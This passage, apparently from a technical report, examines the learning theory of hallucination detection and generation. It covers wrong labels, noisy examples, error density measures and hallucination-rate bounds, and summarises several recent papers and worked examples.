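If at most b labels are wrong, the detector can wait for b + 1 counterexamples before it answers "hallucinates". It then never gives this answer for a model that doesn't hallucinate, because wrong labels alone can produce at most b counterexamples. But if all the labels are correct, it misses every model with b or fewer hallucinations. It can also miss some models with more than b, because wrong labels may hide some of their hallucinations. With b = 10, the detector is certain to catch a model only if it has at least 21 hallucinations, since 10 of them may be mislabeled "true" and the detector needs 11 counterexamples.

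A better rule would not always help. In the earlier example, K is either the even numbers alone or the even numbers and 3, and the model produces 3 and the multiples of 4. The opponent labels every even number true and every odd number, including 3, false. If one label may be wrong, these data fit both candidates. Either K is the even numbers and every label is correct, or K also contains 3 and the label on 3 is wrong. The model hallucinates in the first case but not in the second, and no detector can distinguish them, even with a label on every statement. So the second theorem, which covers every countable collection, fails if a single label can be wrong.

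When some labels may be wrong, whether detection is possible again depends on the collection, as it did not when every label was correct. If each statement gets one label and up to b labels may be wrong, detection is possible exactly when every two candidates differ in at least 2b + 1 statements. Suppose two candidates differ in 2b statements or fewer. The opponent can split these statements into two groups of at most b, then label one group as the first candidate requires and the other as the second requires. Either candidate could then be K, because neither implies more than b errors. If every two candidates differ in at least 2b + 1 statements, every wrong candidate eventually disagrees with more than b labels, while K never does. The detector can use the first candidate on the list with at most b disagreements as its guess at K, and look for model outputs outside that guess, as in the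 first theorem. Engineers rely on the same condition when they design codes that correct up to b errors in a message.

The sets of multiples meet this condition for every b, because any two of them differ in infinitely many numbers. The detector doesn't need to know b, as long as the number of errors is finite. It can score each candidate by adding its position on the list to the number of labels so far that contradict it, and choose the candidate with the lowest score. K's score stops growing after the last wrong label, while the score of every other candidate grows forever. If K = L₂ and the only wrong label is the one on 8, L₂ finishes with a score of 3. L₁ starts lower but gains a point for every odd number that the opponent labels false.

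On such a collection, the detector can catch even a single hallucination that is mislabeled. Suppose the model produces the multiples of 4 plus the number 3, and the opponent labels 3 true. The detector still settles on L₂, queries the model, finds that it produces 3, and answers "hallucinates". For other collections, tolerating a small density of errors is another solution, since finitely many wrong labels cannot change a long-run share.

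### Asking more than once

Suppose three people label every statement and at least two of them are always right. The majority label is then always correct, so the second theorem applies unchanged.

Real labellers can't guarantee this. If each of the three independently makes mistakes 5% of the time, the majority is wrong for about 0.7% of statements. An infinite list would therefore contain infinitely many wrong majorities, and one is enough to make the simple detector flag a clean model. A larger panel of fixed size makes wrong majorities rarer, which delays this error but doesn't prevent it.

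The solution is to require more labels for statements further down the list. The detector ignores the statement in position i until that statement has at least i labels, then follows the majority. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of labels, so these chances have a finite sum over the whole list. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the detector then follows only finitely many wrong majorities. If labels keep arriving for every statement, detection in the limit is again possible for every countable collection, even if each label has a 40% chance of being wrong.

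This works because the errors are random. If an opponent arranges them, knowing that the majority label for each statement will eventually be right isn't enough. Suppose the candidates are N and every set formed by removing one number from N, and the model produces every number. The opponent labels 1 false and all other numbers true until the detector answers "hallucinates". It then labels 1 true until most of the labels for 1 are true, and does the same with 2, 3 and so on. If the detector at some point stops answering "hallucinates" for good, the opponent keeps labelling the current number false forever, so that number is false and the detector is wrong. Otherwise K = N, and the detector answers "hallucinates" infinitely often about a model that doesn't hallucinate.

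### False statements among the examples

The published theorems on errors mostly concern generation and identification from unlabelled examples. The examples are supposed to be true, but the opponent inserts some false ones without marking them.

*Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) proved that generation in the limit remains possible for every countable collection of infinite languages if the number of false examples is finite. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) describes the main idea. Once enough examples have arrived, the second half of them contains no false ones, so a suitable algorithm can use that half alone.

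In another method, Mehrotra and colleagues add to the collection every set that differs from a candidate in only finitely many statements. The enlarged collection is still countable, and it contains the set of statements the opponent shows, including the false ones. An algorithm that generates from this set will eventually produce only members of K, because it must output unseen statements and the opponent eventually shows every false statement in the set.

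A detector can't use this trick, because its verdict can depend on a single statement. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a case where K is either N without 1 or N without 2. If the opponent shows every number, one example must be false, but it could be either 1 or 2. A generator can still safely output numbers above 2. But a model that produces every number except 2 hallucinates only if K lacks 1, so no detector can reliably tell whether it hallucinates.

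Even for generation, one false example can do great harm when there is a deadline, as Raman and Raman prove for uniform generation. The following example, which isn't from their paper, shows how. Suppose numbers come in infinitely many colours, and each candidate contains all the numbers of one colour except those with a particular ending. The forbidden ending has one digit in the first colour, red, two digits in the second, and so on.

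Without errors, one example is enough. If the algorithm sees a red 47, 7 is a permitted last digit, so it can output a red 57. But if one example may be false, the opponent can show ten red numbers with ten different last digits. Any of the ten could be the false one, so every new red number is risky. The opponent can do the same with a hundred examples in the second colour and a thousand in the third, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

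Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, showed that only the first false example makes this kind of difference. If a collection can be uniformly generated despite one false example, it can be uniformly generated despite any finite number, though the algorithm may need more examples. The same is true of non-uniform generation, where the deadline may depend on K. Without a deadline, further false examples can matter. Bai and colleagues proved that for every number i, some collection can be generated in the limit with i false examples but not with i + 1. Another collection can be generated with any number of false examples if the algorithm is given a limit on that number, but not if it is given only that the number is finite. By Raman and Raman's theorem, these collections must be uncountable, so they could not occur in the detection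 game.

### Infinitely many errors

Mehrotra and colleagues also allow infinitely many false examples. They prove that generation is possible for every countable collection if the share of false examples tends to zero. The opponent may also leave out true statements, provided infinitely many remain.

Their algorithm ranks the candidates and moves one down whenever too many of the examples so far lie outside it. It can't reject a candidate for lacking an example, because the example may be false. K moves down only finitely many times, so its rank eventually stops changing. The algorithm then outputs statements that K shares with the candidates ranked above it.

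If the share of false examples can stay at some level c, generation is possible for some collections but not for others. Generation is always possible with fewer than 1/c candidates. For example, suppose c is 10% and each of nine candidates lacks at most 10% of the examples. At least 10% of the examples must then belong to all nine, so the candidates have infinitely many statements in common, and these are safe to output. But if c is 50%, two candidates share nothing, and the opponent alternates between them, no algorithm can determine which half of the examples is false.

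Detection is much more fragile, even with labelled data. Suppose the only candidates are L₁, all numbers, and L₂, the even numbers, and that K = L₁. The opponent labels even numbers true at most steps, but at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on it wrongly labels an odd number false. The share of wrong labels tends to zero, yet a detector could see exactly the same data if K were L₂ and every label were correct. The detector therefore can't tell whether a model that produces 3 is hallucinating. This short argument, which is not a published theorem, works for any two different candidates if the opponent may repeat examples, because the opponent can then space out the statements on which the candidates differ.

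Some older results on identification may be more useful for detection, because an identifier can be turned into a detector. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a 1994 work by Jain that allowed infinitely many false examples but limited their density. Later studies by others required every corrupted example to be close to some true string, as it would be after a small spelling mistake.

*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops the assumption that some candidate is correct. The learner sees unlabelled examples drawn at random from an arbitrary distribution and tries to name the candidate with the highest probability of containing the next one. If some candidate attains the highest probability, the learner's expected shortfall from it shrinks at an almost exponential rate. If the candidates only approach the best possible probability without reaching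 it, the shortfall can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

This goal doesn't penalise a candidate for containing false statements. If one candidate contains every possible statement, the learner can always name it, and a detector that relied on this answer would clear every model. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also ask the learner to name a best candidate that has no other best candidate strictly inside it. Their algorithm for this version requires at least one best candidate to have a tell-tale made up of statements that can be drawn, which is a new form of Angluin's condition. For generation, they count any statement that can be drawn as valid, so a popular myth in the data would count as true.

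### Random flips

The simplest kind of error in random labelled data is an independent flip, where each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed that a learner can overcome such errors by choosing the detector that disagrees with the fewest labels.

A perfect detector disagrees with a share η of the labels, namely the flipped ones. A detector that misjudges a share ε of the statements disagrees with a share η + ε(1 − 2η). The difference between the two is ε(1 − 2η), so the flips make the difference smaller by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to measure a difference grows with the square of its inverse, which leads to Angluin and Laird's bound for a finite class H that contains a perfect detector:

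2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is the price of the flips, but the ε² makes the bound larger than it needs to be. With no flips, a million candidate detectors, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, it gives about 350,000 labels, although 1,700 are enough. A sharper calculation compares each bad detector with the perfect one only on statements where they disagree. The bad detector can do as well as the perfect one only if at least half of the labels on those statements are flipped. By a standard inequality (the Chernoff bound), it is then enough to have

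ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))) labels.

| Flip rate η | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Angluin and Laird's bound | Sharper calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 350,000 | 1,700 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 430,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 970,000 | 8,400 |
| 40% | 25 | 8,800,000 | 83,000 |

Training can therefore succeed even when 40% of the labels are wrong, but it takes about 50 times as many labels as when none are.

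Wrong labels cause a different problem when the labels are used to test whether one particular model hallucinates. Suppose 1% of the model's outputs are hallucinations and experts independently mislabel 5% of outputs. Among 299 outputs, they will label about 15 true ones false, so a single output labeled false no longer proves that the model hallucinates.

Second opinions solve this with relatively few extra labels, because only the outputs that the first expert calls false need them. Suppose eight more experts label each of those outputs and the majority of all nine decides. With about 460 labels in total, the chance of catching the model is 95%, and the chance of wrongly flagging a clean model is below 1%. With perfect labels, a 95% chance of catching the model requires 299 labels.

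### Errors that people share

Second opinions help only if the experts make different mistakes. If all nine believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will all label that statement true, and a model that repeats it will pass.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a trained detector can be. Suppose 1% of the statements are myths that every labeller believes. If H contains a detector that accepts these myths and is otherwise perfect, it agrees with every label, so the learner will choose it over the correct one. This detector is wrong on 1% of statements, and more labels of the same kind won't reduce that error. In this sense, a shared error on 1% of statements is worse than random flips on 40%, which a learner can overcome with enough data.

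Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied the worst case, in which an opponent replaces a share β of the random examples with any statements and labels it chooses. They showed that, for almost any class of detectors, a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if β is less than ε/(1 + ε). To guarantee an error below 1%, a learner can therefore tolerate no more than about 0.99% of such examples.

To see why, take two detectors that disagree on a share ε of the statements. Correctly labeled examples of these statements arrive at a rate of (1 − β)ε, and the opponent can add examples with the opposite labels at a rate of β. When β = ε/(1 + ε), the two rates are equal, so the learner receives the same mixture of examples whichever detector is correct.

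Labellers are rarely malicious, but the false beliefs they share may be particularly harmful for hallucination detection. Language models learn from text written by people who hold the same beliefs, so a model is likely to repeat some of the falsehoods that labellers fail to notice.

### An experiment with wrong labels

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested how wrong labels affect detectors. They cite Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that the language model BERT, when used to classify text, was robust to random label errors but quite vulnerable to errors that depended on the text. To test whether hallucination detectors have the same weakness, they used TRIVIA+, a dataset they built from 3,224 answers by three language models. Each answer comes with a question and a source text, and counts as a hallucination if it contains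 anything that the source contradicts or doesn't mention. About 35% of the answers are hallucinations by this definition.

The labelling was difficult, partly because some sources are very long. Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this figure should have been at least 92%, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes, though the gap is small.

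Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence for part of the data. For the rest they used three, after dropping several weak annotators. They identified these annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's reliability from how often that person agrees with the others. Some of the resulting labels, which they call clean, are probably wrong. Three independent annotators who are each right 77% of the time would produce a correct majority only about 87% of the time, although the annotators who remained were presumably right more than 77% of the time.

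Chen and colleagues then made four sets of noisy labels. For the first, they flipped 15% of the clean labels at random. The second and third also had 15% errors, but these came from annotators who had disagreed with the final label. The second set used all the dissenting labels of randomly chosen annotators, and the third used a random selection of dissenting labels from all annotators. A language model acting as a judge labeled the fourth set. Chen and colleagues give the error rate as 15% for all four sets, but they also report that the judge was right only 74.9% of the time, so about 25% of its labels were wrong.

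Noisy training labels did the most damage to a detector made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on all but the longest 16% of the training examples. Its F1 on clean test labels was 0.663 after training on clean labels, 0.643 with the judge's labels, 0.638 and 0.632 with the two kinds of annotator error, and 0.631 with random flips. The F1 of a language model given three labelled examples in its prompt barely changed, from 0.692 with clean labels to between 0.685 and 0.692 with noisy ones. A detector using an automatically improved version of this prompt scored 0.670 with clean labels and between 0.656 and 0.675 with noisy ones.

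These losses are small, and some may be due to chance. They also don't show that errors that depend on the statement are worse than random flips. The paper's introduction says they are, but the results section reports no significant difference, and the figures support the results section. The judge's labels had the most errors but lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 the least. In theory, randomly flipping 15% of the labels has about the same effect as halving the training set, since 1/(1 − 0.3)² is about 2. A detector near the flat end of its learning curve would lose little from that.

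Wrong labels in the test set had a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues kept the training labels clean and scored the detectors against each noisy test set. Random flips made all the detectors look worse. A language-model judge agreed with 74.9% of the clean labels but only 66.4% of the labels after random flips. This is close to the 67.4% expected from the flip rate, and an evaluator who knows that rate can correct for it. Annotators' errors changed F1 less, by between 0.001 and 0.056. Chen and colleagues suggest that people make mistakes on hard answers, where the detectors also make mistakes in both directions, while random flips mostly hit easy answers that the detectors get right.

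The labels from the language-model judge had the opposite effect on F1, which rose for every detector that Chen and colleagues scored against them. It rose most for detectors of the same kind as the judge. The detector with three examples in its prompt went from 0.692 on the clean labels to 0.929 on the judge's, and the one with the improved prompt went from 0.670 to 0.912. F1 rose less for the fine-tuned detector, from 0.663 to 0.708, and for SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between a language model's repeated answers, from 0.675 to 0.763. Accuracy fell for both of these, from 72.7% to 68.5% for the fine-tuned detector and from 75.7% to 74.7% for SelfCheckGPT. The three-example detector's F1 lead over SelfCheckGPT grew from 0.017 on the clean labels to 0.166 on the judge's.

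## How can a tolerated density of errors be defined?

A detector that tolerates some errors needs a measure of how many there are. Karbasi and colleagues pose an open question about a density threshold c and refer to the definition in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025), but they don't say how to apply it to errors. Several definitions are reasonable, and the measured share of a model's outputs that are false can be close to 1 under one definition and close to 0 under another.

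### Upper and lower density

To measure the density of a set A in a set B, Kleinberg and Wei list the members of B in a fixed order, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, and calculate the share of the first N that belong to A:

|A ∩ {b₁, …, b_N}| / N.

The upper density is the limit superior of this share as N grows, which is roughly the highest level the share keeps returning to. The lower density is the limit inferior, the lowest such level. If the share converges, both densities equal its limit.

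For hallucinations, B is the output set G and A is the set of false statements in G. In the earlier example, where K is the even numbers and the model produces the multiples of 3, the outputs alternate between false and true, so both densities are 1/2. If the model produces the multiples of 4 and the number 3, the single error makes up a shrinking share of the list, and both densities are 0. Both densities are also 0 if the model produces the multiples of 4 and every power of 3, although it has infinitely many hallucinations. Up to a million, this model has 250,000 true outputs and 12 false ones.

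The upper and lower densities differ when errors come in longer and longer blocks. Suppose the model produces every positive integer, and those with an even number of digits are false. Then 1 to 9 are true, 10 to 99 are false, 100 to 999 are true, and so on.

| First N outputs | False outputs | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 99 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 999 | 90 | 9.0% |
| 9,999 | 9,090 | 90.9% |
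| 99,999 | 9,090 | 9.1% |

The share of errors never converges. The upper density is 10/11 and the lower density is 1/11, so with a threshold of 50% this model fails under the upper density and passes under the lower. The upper density is the more cautious choice, because if a model's upper density is below c, its share of errors eventually stays below c.

### A measure built for breadth

Kleinberg and Wei designed their measure for a different purpose, to determine how much of K a generator covers, so their B is K and their A is the set of true statements the generator ever outputs. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator for the positive whole numbers that outputs only powers of 10. It is never wrong, but it covers at most seven of the first million numbers.

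Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors, and the lower density of its outputs in K always exceeds a fixed positive constant. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) asks what the best possible constant is, and according to Cai and colleagues it is 1/2. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more, because an opponent can keep showing the first statement in K that neither side has used, and so take half of K.

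We can infer little about a model's hallucination density from its breadth. Suppose K is the even numbers. A model that produces every number covers all of K, and half its outputs are false. A model that produces the multiples of 3 covers a third of K, and half its outputs are also false. A model that produces the multiples of 4 covers half of K without any errors.

### The order of the list

For the same model and the same K, the density can change if we list the outputs in a different order. Suppose again that the model outputs the multiples of 3 and K is the even numbers. In the usual order, 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on, half of the outputs are false. But we could list nine true outputs, 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 54, then the false output 3, then the next nine true ones, then 9, and so on. This list also contains every output exactly once, because neither the true nor the false outputs ever run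 out, but only 10% of them are false. If we put the false outputs only at positions 1, 10, 100 and so on, the density is 0. Whenever a model has infinitely many true outputs and infinitely many false ones, we can get any density from 0 to 1 by choosing the order.

We therefore have to fix the order before measuring the density of errors, and the order should reflect something that matters. Listing statements from shortest to longest gives most of the weight to long statements, although it seems neutral. If the number of possible outputs grows tenfold with each extra word, about 90% of the outputs of up to 50 words have exactly 50 words. Setting a maximum length makes G finite, so the share of false outputs no longer depends on the order, but the longest outputs still largely determine that share.

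Cai and colleagues interpret the order as a ranking by importance and note that different users may rank the same outputs differently. They prove that a generator can reach the optimal lower density of 1/2 in any finite number of orders at once. This helps a generator, which can choose its outputs to suit all the rankings. But a detector has to judge a given model, whose error density may exceed the threshold in one order but not in another.

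Even in a sensible order, the density can hide a large gap or cluster of errors in one part of the list. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) raises this objection for breadth, because a generator can miss an arbitrarily long stretch of K and still have a high overall density. The paper proposes using lower Banach density, which depends on the worst stretches anywhere in the list as well as its beginning.

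The objection applies to errors too. Suppose a model produces every number and is wrong about ten numbers in a row after 1,000, twenty after a million, thirty after a billion, and so on. Its hallucination density is 0. But for any length n, some stretch of n consecutive outputs is entirely false, so the corresponding Banach density of errors is 1. If neighbouring statements are about the same subject, someone who asks just about that subject could get only false answers.

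### Distinct outputs, time steps and draws

Density counts each statement once, no matter how often the model produces it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, instead use the fraction of time steps at which an algorithm outputs something wrong, and take the limit superior of that fraction. A third option is the hallucination rate, the probability that a randomly drawn output is false.

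The following table compares the three measures for three imaginary models, each after about a million outputs.

| Model | Distinct outputs that are false | Steps with an error | Chance that the next output is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one true statement 99.9% of the time and otherwise invents a new falsehood | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Repeats one myth 10% of the time and otherwise gives a new true statement | 0.0001% | 10% | 10% |
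| Never repeats itself, made errors 2% of the time in the first half, and none since an update | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The first model produces about 1,000 falsehoods in a million steps, so only about 0.1% of its steps are wrong. But it has about 1,001 distinct outputs, and all except one are false. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that an algorithm in the generation game can exploit this difference by repeating a true statement until the opponent shows it. They therefore also study algorithms that are not allowed to repeat an output, for which the share of wrong steps equals the share of distinct outputs that are false.

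If a model's outputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the share of wrong steps approaches the hallucination rate in the long run. The two differ when the model changes, as in the last row of the table.

The best measure depends on the use. Someone asking a chatbot a question would want to know the chance that the next answer is false. Someone who uses a model to fill a database and then deletes the duplicates would want to know what share of the distinct outputs is false.

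The hallucination rate doesn't depend on how we list the statements, so we don't have to choose an order. But it varies with what people ask, so a model that is accurate for one group of users may be unreliable for another. We also can't determine the rate from the membership queries in the detection game.

### What tolerance buys a generator

The published theorems on tolerated hallucination concern generating statements, not detecting false ones. Generation in the limit normally allows only finitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many, as long as the fraction of time steps with an error is at most some level β in the limit. They require the opponent to show a new example at every step, because it could otherwise raise this fraction by repeating old ones.

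Generation is already possible without this tolerance for every countable collection of infinite languages, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making errors. The tolerance makes generation possible for some uncountable collections, even with β = 0, which allows infinitely many errors as long as their share of the outputs tends to zero.

The paper's example uses an infinite tree in which every node has two children. The top node is layer 1, and each node in layer n holds n statements. Each candidate for K contains every statement on one endless path down from the top. When the opponent shows a statement, all the other statements at the same node must also be true, so the algorithm can safely output one that the opponent hasn't shown. It has no safe output only when the opponent has just shown the last statement at a node. Completing 100 nodes takes the opponent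 at least 5,050 steps, so the algorithm makes at most 100 errors in that time, or 2%. For 1,000 nodes, the error rate is at most 0.2%.

The opponent can nevertheless force an error at every node. It shows all the statements at one node, waits for the algorithm's next output, and then continues down a branch that doesn't contain that output. Therefore, no algorithm can generate from this collection with only finitely many errors.

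Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that for any β above 0, some collection allows generation with a share of errors β but not with any smaller share, so every increase in the tolerated share makes generation possible for new collections. For β = 30%, we can modify the tree so that K contains ten statements at each node on its path. Eight are the same for every candidate that passes through the node, and the other two can be any two of 20 further statements. The opponent shows the eight fixed statements first. The algorithm has a safe output for the first seven of the ten steps but not for the last three, because the opponent can choose the remaining two statements and the next node to avoid everything the algorithm has guessed. Each node has 11 children, so at least one branch is always free of guesses.

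Even when errors are tolerated, if K can be any infinite set of numbers, an opponent can prevent the algorithm from ever being right by always showing a number larger than any that either side has mentioned so far. Tolerance also doesn't always improve breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues give a collection for which an algorithm can generate with finitely many errors but can cover only a share of K that shrinks to zero, and allowing more errors doesn't increase that share.

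The detection game uses only countable collections, so none of these differences arises there.

### Errors under a deadline

When a generator has to cover K quickly, tolerating errors helps even for countable collections. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) ranks all statements by preference, for example from simplest to most complicated. The statement in position i of K counts towards the generator's breadth only if the generator outputs it by a deadline D(i). If D(i) = i², the tenth statement must appear within 100 steps. The generator is not allowed to repeat itself, so the share of wrong steps is also the share of false outputs.

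Ganju and colleagues prove that, for some countable collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors can have a timely lower density of 0, however generous the deadlines are. A simpler example than their general construction shows why. Suppose K is either the set of all positive whole numbers or one of the sets L¹, L², L³ and so on, where Lʲ contains the powers of 10 and the numbers from 1 to j. The opponent begins as if K were L¹ and shows 1, 10, 100 and so on. To stop making errors on L¹, the generator must eventually restrict itself to powers of 10. The opponent waits until the deadlines for very many other numbers have passed, then shows 2 and continues as if K were L², and so on. K turns out to be the set of all positive whole numbers, but at the end of each wait the generator has covered almost none of the numbers whose deadlines have passed.

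The generator can avoid this only if it keeps trying numbers, such as 7, that may be false. Ganju and colleagues show that it can reach a timely lower density of 1/2, the best possible, while its share of errors shrinks to zero. The deadlines must grow faster than linearly in i.

The number of errors it needs depends on the deadlines. To have any timely breadth in the worst case, the expected number of errors by step t has to be at least on the order of the number of deadlines that have passed by then. With D(i) = i², this is about 1,000 errors in the first million steps, or 0.1%. If the deadlines double each time, so that D(i) = 2ⁱ, about 20 errors are enough. But if D(i) = 100i, the generator has to be wrong about 1% of the time forever, so its share of errors can't shrink to zero. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

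A generator that makes a few errors may therefore be more useful than one that makes none, which is a reason to set c above zero. But the result doesn't help a detector determine whether a model's error density is above or below c.

### Approximate answers in older learning theory

Learning theorists considered tolerating errors long before anyone applied the idea to language models. In *Machine Inductive Inference and Language Identification*, Case and Lynes (1982) allowed a learner's final guess to differ from K in a limited number of statements, called anomalies. Osherson and Weinstein separately did the same. An anomaly is either a false statement the guess includes or a true one it leaves out.

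When the learner sees only true examples, allowing each extra anomaly makes more collections learnable. For example, no learner can exactly identify the earlier collection of N and every set formed by removing one number from it. If one anomaly is allowed, the learner can always name N, which is wrong about at most one number. If K may lack up to two numbers, allowing one anomaly is no longer enough.

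Tabe and Zeugmann report in *Two Variations of Inductive Inference of Languages from Positive Data* that tolerating anomalies adds no learning power when the learner sees both positive and negative examples. Their result covers listed collections in which a program can decide membership, where labels already allow a learner to identify K exactly. Tolerance and negative examples are partial substitutes, since either can make up for what positive examples leave undecided.

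An approximate guess of this kind isn't good enough for the original detection game. If K is N without 7 and the learner guesses N, a detector that relies on this guess will report no hallucinations for a model that produces 7. But when G is infinite, a finite number of anomalies can't change the density of its errors, so the guess would give the right hallucination density.

Later criteria allowed infinitely many anomalies. Without a further restriction, this would often be meaningless, because a learner that named the odd numbers when K was the even numbers would count as successful. Theorists therefore limited the density of the anomalies. Royer's *Inductive inference of approximations* (1986) is an early work on the density of errors, and Fulk and Jain also studied approximate inference in 1994. One standard measure, asymptotic disagreement, is the limit superior, as n grows, of the share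 of the first n natural numbers on which two sets disagree. In Kleinberg and Wei's terms, it is the upper density of the disagreements among all natural numbers.

Hallucination density instead measures errors among the model's own outputs, so a guess with low asymptotic disagreement can still be useless for detecting them. Suppose K contains every number except the powers of 10, and a learner guesses N. The asymptotic disagreement is 0. But if the model produces only powers of 10, all its outputs are false, and a detector that used the guess would find no errors.

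### Learning with a small hallucination rate

In statistical learning theory, tolerating errors usually means allowing a small probability of error. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) applies this idea to the hallucination rate. The learner receives n random examples, all true, and must produce a model whose hallucination rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. ε and δ play the same roles as in PAC learning, but the learner produces a generator instead of a detector.

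A learner can succeed with a model that repeats the training examples at random, which never hallucinates but never produces anything new. Wu and colleagues therefore consider a learner that must choose a model from a given class, and show that this learner can fail even when the class contains only two models.

In their example, one model outputs random points between 0 and 0.5 and the other outputs random points between 0.5 and 1. Every point in one half is a fact, while in the other half only a huge but finite random set of points are facts. Half of the training examples come from each side. With n examples, the learner will probably see different points scattered over both halves, so it can't tell which half is entirely true. The hallucination rate is 0% if it chooses the model for that half and 100% if it chooses the other model, because a random point has no chance of hitting a finite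 set. For any number of examples, there is a set of facts for which the learner chooses the wrong model with a probability of more than one third.

More true examples don't solve this problem, but prior knowledge about the set of facts can. Wu and colleagues show that if the set belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, a learner can achieve a low hallucination rate and still produce as much information as the source of its examples, provided it is free to output any distribution. A learner restricted to a fixed class of models can fail even when there are only two possible sets of facts.

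Finite VC dimension was not enough to train a detector from true statements alone, but a generator, unlike a detector, can avoid uncertain statements.

### A lower bound from the Is-It-Valid task

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum hallucination rate for base models, which are trained only to imitate a large body of text. It divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements V and errors E, and assumes that the training text contains only valid statements.

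They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly from E. The base model itself serves as the classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

hallucination rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

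Here δ measures poor calibration and is unrelated to the δ in PAC learning. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the statements the model accepts. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training objective keeps this difference small.

The factor of 2 comes from both kinds of classifier mistake. An error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model outputs it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training distribution, they make up 5% of the test. A well-calibrated model still gives about 10% of its probability to statements the classifier rejects. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the remainder, at least about 10% − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

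The bound can be large for birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of the test and δ is 2%, the model's hallucination rate is at least 37.7%. Kalai and colleagues also recover an earlier result about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

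For such facts, every well-calibrated base model would fail a threshold of 10%. A model can avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating its training text, but it then poorly imitates the language it was trained on. Further training may also lower the error rate while making the model less calibrated.

The bound doesn't show that a separate detector would fail. The Is-It-Valid classifier uses only the base model's probabilities, whereas a detector could use labels or look up the birthday. The errors the classifier is tested on are also random members of E, and may be quite unlike the errors the model tends to make.

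### Inevitable but rare

Some computability theorists argue that every language model must hallucinate, because for any model they can construct a set of correct answers that differs from the model's answers on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that hallucinations on an infinite set of inputs cannot be eliminated, but argues that their probability matters more in practice than their number. It concludes that enough good-quality training data and a suitable algorithm can make this probability negligible, whatever the correct answers are and however the inputs are distributed.

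These two claims are compatible. Suppose a model answers every question of up to 100 words correctly and every longer question incorrectly. It makes infinitely many errors, and if we list all possible questions from shortest to longest, the density of errors is 1. But if only one in 1,000 of the questions people ask it is longer than 100 words, the model's hallucination rate on those people's questions is 0.1%.

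The result is also compatible with the lower bound of Kalai and colleagues, because more data can reduce the share of facts that the model has seen only once. The paper claims only that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exists, not that anyone could realistically assemble it. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the training data would have to cover almost everyone users ask about.

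## Is it easier to decide whether the density exceeds a threshold?

Although threshold detection tolerates more errors in the model than the original task, it is generally harder for a detector with labels, because no finite number of labelled outputs determines the long-run share of errors. It becomes possible again if the model is guaranteed to meet a suitable condition. When the detector sees only true statements, a threshold makes detection easier for some collections and makes no difference for others.

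Nobody seems to have published a direct answer to Karbasi and colleagues' question about thresholds. The closest papers study generators with a limited error rate. Arguments below that don't name a source were worked out for this report and are not published theorems.

### An opponent who keeps changing the density

Suppose the detector is given from the start that K is the set of even numbers. The model produces every even number and perhaps some odd ones, and the threshold c is 10%. The detector guesses whether the upper density of hallucinations exceeds c, answering "above" for yes and "below" for no.

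The opponent begins by adding the odd numbers to G one by one. If the detector never answered "above", G would end up containing all the odd numbers, half of the model's outputs would be false, and the detector would be wrong forever. So a working detector must eventually answer "above". The opponent then leaves out all further odd numbers. If the detector kept answering "above", G would contain only finitely many odd numbers and the density would be 0, so the detector must eventually answer "below". The opponent then starts adding odd numbers again and repeats the cycle. The detector's answer keeps changing forever, so it fails whatever the density turns out to be.

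The detector can query numbers far ahead, but only finitely many at each step, so the opponent can keep the answers it has already given and change its policy for the remaining numbers. The opponent must also choose G before the game starts, which it can do by simulating the detector's program to work out the whole exchange.

The same opponent loses the original game. Once it puts one odd number into G, a detector that checks 1, 3, 5 and so on will find that number, answer "hallucinates" and never change its answer. Labels don't help with the threshold, since the detector already knows which numbers are true.

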